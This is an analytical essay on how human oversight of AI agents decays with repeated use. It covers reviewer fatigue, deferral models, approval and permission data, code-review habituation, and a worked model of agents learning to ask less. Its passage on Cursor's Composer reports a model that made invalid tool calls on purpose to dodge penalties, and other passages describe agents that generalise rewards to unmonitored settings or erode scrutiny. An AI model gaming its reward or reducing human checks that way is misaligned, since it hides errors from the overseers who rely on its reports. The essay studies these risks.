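A computer simulated the expert by giving the correct label with probability *w*(*n*) and a random wrong one otherwise. One test based the expert's decline on a published study in which the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients for further examination fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still performed better than the alternatives, but the expert's answers in this test were also simulated, and the images were of colon tissue rather than mammograms.

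The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the reviewer doesn't recover within a session. A real system can easily count requests, but that count leaves out the reviewer's other work, so a developer who has spent six hours in meetings would still start at zero.

### Reading the recent record

Mou and colleagues instead let the routing rule adjust as the expert's accuracy changes over time. Their optimal rule makes the same comparison as before, except that the expert's chance of being right can vary from moment to moment. In the simpler of two versions, the system learns a separate deferral output for each position in a session, such as the tenth image or the thirtieth. The other version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. With each new case, the network also receives whether the expert's last known answer was right.

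The system receives the expert's result only on cases it defers, and only if somebody later establishes the correct answer. Otherwise, it keeps using the last result it has.

Mou and colleagues took three patterns of decline from real people who had each labelled 200 small photographs. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, another lapsed briefly and recovered, and the third declined gently in the second half. Simulated experts followed these patterns over sessions of 50 images, with the following results:

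| Pattern | Ordinary learning to defer | Recurrent version | Recurrent version with no record of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Gentle decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The last column shows that the expert's recent record contributed very little. The system had trained on the same pattern it met in the test, so it could rely mostly on how far the session had gone. The record helped more when the expert departed from that pattern. When the sharply declining expert's accuracy temporarily fell by another 15 percentage points, the record improved the system's accuracy by 0.6 points, which is still small compared with the fall.

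Mou and colleagues also replayed the three people's real answers. The recurrent version beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. This is better evidence than the simulation, because real people's errors depend on the image as well as the time. But the three people were far from typical, since accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions for only 18 of the 2,571 people in the dataset.

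The method also did better on chest X-rays and on posts that might contain hate speech. For the X-rays, the simulated expert followed a pattern from a study of radiology trainees, whose work got worse during each day and partly recovered around midday. The average score rose from 0.792 to 0.836, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For hate speech, Mou and colleagues invented three patterns, and the recurrent version gained 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

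The X-ray result is weak evidence about real hospitals. Mou and colleagues first scaled the simulated expert's decline from fatigue to the range of accuracies measured in real radiologists, about 70% to 89%. They report that this decline was too small to change whether the AI or the expert should decide, so accounting for fatigue would have made little difference on this task. They therefore exaggerated the decline until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and they describe the result as a stress test.

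The system may also fail to detect when a tired expert has recovered. If it stops deferring to the expert, it gets no new results that would show the recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally defer to the expert as a test.

They also warn that the system reduces human oversight whenever it rates the expert as unreliable. That is sensible if the AI's own accuracy is well established. But if the person is there because nobody is sure how far to trust the AI, a reviewer's tiredness is a reason to wait for a rested one, and the routing rule has no option to wait.

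### A reviewer with limited capacity

The two methods classify images and posts, which have correct answers, but approval requests often don't. Turan, who applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to a coding agent, had three language models simulate reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. People might agree more or less than these models did, but a system that learns from one reviewer's overrides will partly learn that person's tolerance for risk.

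Turan's main simulation uses one person's labels. A filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the agent asks the reviewer about any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run without the reviewer being asked. If the reviewer never tired, the best policy would be to ask about almost all of these deliberately difficult actions, because the filter can't reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

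The simulated reviewer does tire, losing reliability with each request beyond a fixed capacity. The best policy is then to ask about fewer actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass at that threshold | Dangerous actions that pass when the agent asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
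| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Raising the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 reduced harm more than choosing the best threshold did. Even when the agent asked about everything, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 let through fewer dangerous actions than one with a capacity of 25 did at the best threshold.

Asking about everything does worse because requests about harmless actions tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. The simulated reviewer's reliability never falls below 20%, so asking about a dangerous action always gives some chance of stopping it. If the agent could present the riskiest actions first, adding the others afterward would never reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. A coding agent can seldom do this, since it usually has to settle one action before it knows what the next will be.

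The benefit of asking less follows from the assumed fatigue curve, in which the reviewer also starts out making no mistakes. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, testers missed most of them even early in a session. If that study is typical, keeping a reviewer fresh would raise the catch rate by only about 12 percentage points, and the reviewer would still miss most dangerous commands.

None of these models includes complacency either. In Turan's simulation and in FALCON, a reviewer who has had few requests stays alert, no matter how long the agent has gone without a serious mistake. FALCON also resets the expert at the start of each session, which may be a reasonable way to model fatigue but not learned trust.

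## How does checking of AI change with repeated use?

With repeated use, people approve more of what AI agents propose and comment less on each item. It is harder to tell whether they also miss more errors, because most field data show which items people approved but not which of those were wrong. Experimenters can measure this by planting errors themselves.

### One dangerous command

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

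The catch rate was 13.6%, with 143 testers rejecting the command. Because there were so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is why the others approved it. Some probably didn't read it, and others may have recognised the danger but approved it anyway because nothing was at stake. The experiment therefore can't show how many testers would have approved the same command at work.

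The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. It seems unlikely that this was because the later commands happened to be harder to recognise, since the automated classifier blocked about the same share of commands however long the session had lasted.

Anthropic also compared the testers with the classifier on each command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, those figures imply the following split:

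| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might read them more carefully than these testers did, but the experiment didn't test that.

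People did much better in another experiment from the same month, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 34 participants who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped the other 60%. Salerno and colleagues describe the task as supervising a simulated day of an agent's work, so supervision was the participants' main job. Each participant also met seven overreaching actions instead of one. Competing work and rare targets both lower detection in laboratory studies, which may explain part of the difference. The planted actions also differed, so comparing the two catch rates can't show how much either factor matters. Still, people who answer permission prompts can have a catch rate well above 13.6%.

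### Approvals in everyday use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject one. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, while few people have a preference about which command lists the files in a folder. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

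An earlier Anthropic post reported that users approved 93% of prompts. The rise to 97% could come from stronger habits, a more reliable agent or a different mix of users, but the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have turned off in advance. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

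Fatigue may pass overnight, but these settings keep reducing checking until somebody removes them. The 97% figure also covers only users who have chosen to keep receiving prompts, who are the ones who have given up the least control.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default approver for users who had not already chosen another setting. In October, it announced that the same default would reach most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week, and that administrators at larger organisations would get an email before the change applied to them.

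Besides the experiment, Anthropic based the decision on real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

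These sessions involved real projects, unlike the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Someone about to work on a live database might well switch to manual approval as a precaution. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if manual approval were safer for any given task. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so neither is the rate of serious harm in ordinary use.

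Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It built the classifier, ran the experiment and announced the findings with the new default. It also reports that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

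Anthropic's comparison is with a typical user, not a careful one. In an earlier post, it called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The case for the new default therefore depends on how few users review every action. The experiment and the settings data both suggest that few do, but neither gives a reliable estimate.

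### Seven months of code review

A permission prompt takes a second to answer, whereas a pull request may contain hundreds of lines of code. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or leave comments without a verdict. Yu and colleagues collected 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten of them, with a median of 17. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results:

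| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely and 20% stayed the same.

Better code could produce the same figures. Suppose that 20% of the early pull requests needed changes and reviewers noticed 56% of those, so that they asked for changes in 11.2% of reviews. That rate would fall to 5.6% if the code stayed equally bad and reviewers noticed only 28% of the pull requests that needed changes. It would also fall to 5.6% if reviewers still noticed 56% but only 10% of pull requests needed changes. The share of pull requests with an unnoticed problem would rise from 8.8% to 14.4% in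 the first case and fall to 4.4% in the second.

To distinguish these possibilities, Yu and colleagues first compared AI code with human code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below approval of AI code, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. However, the agents received updates during 2025, and if those updates improved their code, that would also have raised approval for AI code alone.

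In a second test, Yu and colleagues checked whether approval followed the calendar date, as it should if software updates were responsible, or each reviewer's own experience. They fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers and found that experience predicted approval while the date added very little. This is better evidence against the updates, but date and experience are still hard to separate for one person with 17 reviews, because both increase with every review. Teams also learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, so an experienced reviewer may receive better pull requests than they did as a beginner, even from an unchanged agent.

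Yu and colleagues favour habituation mainly because comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely moved commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more often but keep inspecting as closely. That doesn't follow, because someone who correctly believes errors have become rarer has good reason to inspect less.

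The study also did not measure reading time. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but pull requests probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue. The study shows that people's responses to AI code change with experience, but not that they let more defects through. A more direct test of that would be to count the bugs that later turned up in code approved early and late.

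### Whether oversight changes form

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that automatic approval is more common among experienced Claude Code users, who also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic draws the more reassuring conclusion that people change how they exercise oversight as they gain experience, without necessarily giving it up.

The agent also pauses its own work to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of its pauses, 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. These questions may hold a person's attention better than a fixed prompt before every command, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be pausing at the right moments.

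The rise in interruptions also has less encouraging explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by rejecting a request, but those who have turned off approval requests can only interrupt, so some of the increase may be the same corrections made in a different way. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who leave early.

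More importantly, interruptions can replace approvals only if they stop the same errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Interruptions are also poorly suited to preventing dangerous actions, because an approval comes before the action, whereas a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can react. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of the agent's stretches of work without stopping lasted more than 45 minutes, which is a long time to watch a screen on which little goes wrong.

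Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about several kinds of oversight, which makes it possible to check whether individuals substitute one kind for another. Most respondents (57%) said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. Their reasons for intervening resembled those in Anthropic's data. 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

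Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by examining the remaining approval requests more closely or using more safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval of seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They found no significant relationship in any of the 110 combinations of autonomy and safeguards.

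Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Reading a secret file or sending data to an outside service may leave no trace in the code, so code review can miss these actions. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Differences in how often and how long they had used agents explained little of this gap.

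Wu and colleagues surveyed developers only once, so their data can't show that anyone's habits changed. The correlations with autonomy were modest, at 0.16 to 0.43. They also had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast, and the remaining developers were not a representative sample.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they checked the result after the agent finished. Many also said they saved their attention for the most important requests, with 76.6% looking harder at those to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

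This selective attention would be sensible after hundreds of harmless prompts. But if people did this reliably, the testers in Anthropic's experiment should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Either the low stakes made the testers careless or people overestimate how selectively they read.

Together, these studies support part of Anthropic's interpretation. Many experienced users still monitor their agents, but mainly to check whether the work is going in the right direction. This can prevent a lot of wasted effort without making them more likely to stop a harmful command.

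### Checking without finding the error

Even active supervision may fail to find errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks, split into two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct on one task, failed a visible check on another, and passed the visible checks on the third but contained a silent defect. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the total. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

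Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. One participant said they had thought they were doing well, but checked more thoroughly after learning that one solution had failed. So repeated use can improve checking when people find out what they missed.

Feedback changed between rounds, but participants also had more practice by the second round, which presented the correct, silent and visible cases in the same order as the first. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, as 8% of people fixed the hardest defect and 75% fixed the easiest. But Dissanayake and colleagues varied which tasks came first and adjusted for the differences in difficulty.

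The better results did not come from checking more often. In both rounds, about 91% of attempts included some check beyond the compulsory one. What improved was how people checked and what they made of the evidence. The researchers traced all 71 attempts at a silent defect through the steps needed to fix it:

| Step | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Made any additional check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
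| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways. Many of the rest had rerun the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen. Nearly everyone ran some check, so a log of checks would have counted them as supervising the agent, but 61% of the defects survived.

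In 79% of failed attempts, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Their average confidence hardly fell in the second round, even though they had seen their earlier results.

The experiment also casts doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users develop better instincts for when to step in. People who often delegated work to AI agents fixed no more silent defects than people who seldom did. Skill in the programming language mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but experience with agents doesn't seem to substitute for knowing the subject.

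A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across the experiment, participants fixed about two in five silent defects, whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round.

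### Drivers and endoscopists

Drivers of partly automated cars do a job similar to that of someone watching an AI agent. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) describes two studies that each followed drivers for about a month.

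In the first, 29 volunteers drove cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their hands and eyes while the system was on than when they drove unaided. IIHS reports that some became more distracted as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start. While the system was on, one group spent more than 30% of its time on other activities throughout the month. The groups had different software changes, but the researchers couldn't say whether these explained the differences.

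The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation before. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds drivers to pay attention. The system issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Many quickly learned how long they had between reminders, and they became good at answering them. But a driver can answer a reminder without looking at the road, just as a developer can approve a command without reading it, so a prompt response is poor evidence that someone is watching. The two studies included only 43 drivers, too few to show whether the distraction led to crashes.

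*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study of how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and some doctors use AI that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study took place at four centres in Poland, and its main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma.

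Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher. That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 (confidence interval 16 to 105). The Hospitalist reports that every doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

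Complacency in the usual sense can't explain it either, because the doctors had no machine to search for them. They may have lost some skill, or they may have grown used to the system pointing out suspicious spots and searched less actively without it. An average detection rate can't distinguish between these explanations, which differ in how easily the damage could be undone.

AI may also not have caused the fall in detection rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. The study used existing records and didn't assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The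 researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are susceptible, but a centre with an unusually high rate in one period would tend to have a lower one in the next by chance alone.

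## What does each side still learn once checking declines?

A reviewer learns how reliable an AI is mainly by checking its work. An AI that learns from approvals and overrides learns only about the errors the reviewer catches, so both lose the same evidence when checking declines. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests for approval, 50 of them harmful, and the reviewer catches 10% of the harmful ones. The reviewer overrides five requests. To the reviewer, the agent seems right 99.5% of the time, and the agent has evidence that 99.5% of its requests were unnecessary. Neither learns about the other 45 errors unless the damage comes to light some other way.

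### Errors that a trusting person never sees

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine over a long series of decisions, such as a doctor deciding which patients need a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than their own. For each patient, the doctor forms a judgment, sees the machine's recommendation and decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right, but without one the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

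A doctor who trusts the machine biopsies only the patients it flags, so they never discover the illnesses it misses. If they always followed their own judgment, they would biopsy some patients the machine had cleared and eventually find some of those illnesses.

Suppose a better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a worse machine flags 70% and 20%, and the doctor's accuracy is somewhere in between. Each flagged patient who turns out to be ill raises the odds that the machine is the better one by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, while each false alarm halves them. It takes about 2.8 correct flags to offset one false alarm.

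If half of 1,000 patients are ill, the worse machine flags 350 ill patients and 100 healthy ones. Biopsies then confirm 3.5 illnesses for every false alarm, so a doctor who already trusts the machine comes to trust it more. The 150 ill patients it missed get no biopsy, so the doctor doesn't count them as errors. The doctor may keep trusting the worse machine forever, although a run of early errors could lead the doctor to rely on their own judgment again, which would reveal the misses.

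If only 10% of patients are ill, the doctor can also fail to recognise a better machine. It flags 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. Half its alarms are false, so the doctor trusts it less, even though a worse machine would have raised twice as many false alarms. The doctor returns to their own judgment, biopsies some patients the machine had cleared, finds that it was usually right, and starts trusting it again, in a cycle that never ends.

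De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that both failures depend on how common the illness is. With the accuracies assumed here, the doctor never settles on the better machine if fewer than about 23% of patients are ill, and may permanently trust the worse one if more than about 44% are. Someone who keeps overruling a good machine may therefore do so because they lack evidence rather than because they dislike algorithms, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out.

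Some extra distrust can help. When half the patients are ill, the doctor would stop trusting the worse machine if they gave each of its errors about 1.3 times the weight it deserves. But a doctor who gives errors far too much weight may permanently reject a better machine.

The doctor would always learn the truth about the machine if someone revealed the right answer for every patient. The doctor would also learn it by considering the patients without a biopsy, because how often the machine agrees with the doctor's own judgment is evidence too. People can sometimes do something similar. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants adjusted to the quality of human advisers without feedback, for instance when the advice was much less accurate than their own answers.

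Both the model and those experiments involve people who form their own judgment of each case. A developer who approves commands without reading them has no judgment to compare with the agent's. So when checking declines, the developer sees fewer errors and also loses this comparison, which is the best substitute for seeing them.

Developers may also not learn that they answered an approval request wrongly. If they reject a harmless command, it never runs, so they don't find out that it was harmless. Mistakenly approving a harmful command goes undetected until someone notices the damage.

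### What an approval tells the AI

An approval may mean that the reviewer read the request and agreed with it, or that they approved it without checking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of participants wrote rules in advance for when the agent could act, had to ask or must not act. Participants in that group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so an AI that treated approval as proof of correctness would have misjudged those 133 actions.

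More approvals of the same kind would not correct the error. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study models that learn from an automated checker, such as a set of software tests. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the training record looks exactly as it would if all the accepted answers were right, so no monitoring program that sees only this record can detect the errors. Even if the developers know that some accepted answers are wrong, they can't reliably identify which ones from the record, and no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce the errors without also reducing the right answers. Audits that establish whether an accepted answer was correct can provide the information the record lacks.

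These proofs assume a checker that never changes and never rejects a right answer. A human reviewer's catch rate varies, which gives the AI a clue that an automated checker would not. If overrides become more common when the AI asks less often, the reviewer was probably missing errors before.

For an October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed software practitioners, who gave several reasons for approving requests without much thought. One had paid attention to permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, another found it exhausting to read each request and decide, and a third often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. In the survey that followed, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

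Habit, fatigue and time pressure can produce the same record of approvals as a preference for fewer questions, but each calls for a different response. A tired reviewer may do better after a break, and a hurried one after the deadline. Someone who has stopped reading out of habit may need a request that looks different from the others. Asking less gives users what they want only if their approvals reflect that preference. The study relied on people's own accounts, not logs of their decisions, so it can't show what share of approvals each reason explains.

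Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. A user who refuses a command may object only to the method or to the action itself, and an agent that learns only to avoid that command may still do what the user meant to forbid.

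The Hedwig agent already learns from such records by updating a statistical model after each of the developer's decisions (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026). The model uses 13 features of a proposed action, including its size, its security risk, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. After the developer approves five changes to a minor file, for example, the agent becomes less likely to ask about that file in future sessions.

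Hedwig also infers that a developer who approves at least 90% of actions wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts on average, so the rule could treat approval fatigue as a preference. Hedwig has some protection against this because it records how carefully the developer reviews changes, lets developers set firm limits and withdraw permissions, and keeps asking about some structural changes even when the developer approves almost everything. In a test with simulated decision histories, it checked in on 6 of 11 operations for a cautious developer and 4 of 11 for a permissive one. Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users, so nobody knows how it would respond to a developer who gradually stops reading.

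Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that training on human feedback could reinforce poor oversight. If developers treat approvals from tired reviewers as successes, they may train agents to discourage scrutiny. They argue this in a position paper and do not measure the effect.

Products already learn from users' reactions. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on them and can release an updated version every five hours. Its measures of success include whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. An edit with a defect could score well on both if the user doesn't notice it.

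In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways Cursor's Composer model learned to avoid negative feedback. Cursor initially discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Learning from users can therefore lead an AI to ask more questions rather than fewer, depending on which outcomes the training counts.

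### A worked example of the loop

The following numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the loop, not measurements. An agent takes 30 actions a day that it could ask about, and 5% of them are harmful. A harmful action that goes through costs 50 units and each request costs 1, which are the costs Turan uses for a forbidden action that runs and for an unnecessary question. If the agent makes *n* requests a day, the reviewer's catch rate is

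*d* = 0.7 − 0.02*n*

For now, the agent picks its requests at random, so 5% of them are harmful. A request pays for itself on average only if

0.05 × *d* × 50 > 1

which means that the catch rate must be above 0.4. The agent can't observe the catch rate, but it can observe overrides. If the reviewer rejects only harmful actions, the share of requests overridden is 0.05 × *d*, so asking pays when the reviewer overrides more than 2% of requests.

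| Requests a day | Starting catch rate | Actual catch rate | Requests overridden | Daily gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 10% | 0.5% | −22.5 |
| 15 | 70% | 40% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | 56% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 70% | 64% | 3.2% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 40% | 34% | 1.7% | −0.45 |

The daily gain is the harm prevented minus the cost of the requests. It is zero if the agent never asks.

**(a) The agent stops asking.** An agent that asks about all 30 actions sees overrides on only 0.5% of them, so it concludes that asking isn't worthwhile and stops. Stopping is better than making 30 requests a day but worse than making seven. The agent can't discover that seven would be better, because without requests it gets no overrides to learn from. If it also assumes the reviewer catches everything, it will believe 0.5% of its actions are harmful when the true figure is 5%.

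Researchers who study how machines learn by trial and error have a formal version of this problem, in which an agent sees its rewards only some of the time. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin or a large one, but can see what they are worth only after pressing a button. If the agent assumes that anything unknown is good, which is a common way to encourage exploration, it takes the small coin, which is closer, and never presses the button. To learn which coin is better, it has to press the button, even though that isn't part of the best route. Likewise, an agent that makes only requests that look worthwhile may never learn that the reviewer would be attentive if asked less often.

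An agent may also apply what it learned under supervision even when nobody is checking. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) finds that agents can wrongly extend rewards from monitored situations to unmonitored ones, which may lead to unsafe behaviour.

**(b) The agent adjusts gradually.** Suppose the agent asks a little more often when overrides exceed 2% and a little less often when they fall below that. It settles at 15 requests a day, where the catch rate is exactly 40%. The daily gain at that point is zero, so the reviewer's work achieves nothing overall.

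The agent asks too often because its 2% rule doesn't account for the way each extra request lowers the catch rate for all the others. An agent that accounted for this would make seven or eight requests a day, for a gain of 2.8.

**(c) The agent keeps a few requests.** Suppose the agent cuts back to three requests a day instead of stopping completely. The catch rate recovers to 64% and overrides rise to 3.2%, so the agent learns that asking is worthwhile after all and starts asking more often. If it went straight back to 30 requests a day, the catch rate would collapse again. If it increased them gradually using the 2% rule, it would end up at 15.

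At three requests a day, the agent would see about one override every ten days. It would need about 860 requests, or more than nine months, for an override rate of 3.2% to be two standard errors above the 2% threshold. In practice, it would have to resume on weaker evidence.

**(d) Trust grows.** Now suppose that months of apparently good work reduce the starting catch rate from 70% to 40%. Even a single request a day then faces a catch rate below 40%, so no number of requests pays. More generally, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d*₀ the starting catch rate, *L* the loss from a harmful action and *c* the cost of a request, asking can't pay when

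*p* × *d*₀ × *L* ≤ *c*

Keeping three requests a day no longer helps, because overrides stay at 1.7% and confirm that asking isn't worthwhile.

This state is neglect if the reviewer could do better with reasonable effort. Raising the catch rate from 40% back to 70% would prevent an average of 0.75 units of harm per request. If the extra effort is a smaller burden than that harm, the reviewer is checking too little, and the agent makes this permanent when it stops asking. In case (a), neglect can set in even though the reviewer would still attend to a few requests, because the agent has no evidence that the reviewer would do so.

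The errors reviewers miss also contribute to the loss of trust in case (d). At 30 requests a day, the reviewer catches about one of the ten or eleven harmful actions each week, so the agent seems ten times safer than it is.

### Better selection

If the agent chooses its requests well enough that 10% of them are harmful instead of 5%, asking pays when

0.10 × *d* × 50 > 1

The required catch rate falls to 20%. Even a reviewer whose starting catch rate has fallen to 40% is then useful for up to nine requests a day, and five a day would gain 2.5 units. With a starting catch rate of 70%, the best number is 12 or 13 requests a day, which would gain 15.6 units.

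Choosing requests well matters more here than finding the ideal number of random ones. The 30 daily actions cause 75 units of harm if nobody checks them. Seven random requests prevent about 13% of that harm, while 12 well-chosen ones prevent about 37%.

### When the agent should hold the action

In these cases, the agent either asks or acts alone. Asking is less useful when the reviewer isn't paying attention, but that doesn't make it safer to act alone. The agent could also hold the action until someone can check it properly.

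A classifier can give its own diagnosis instead of deferring to a tired radiologist, but an agent that doesn't ask a tired reviewer takes the action without review.

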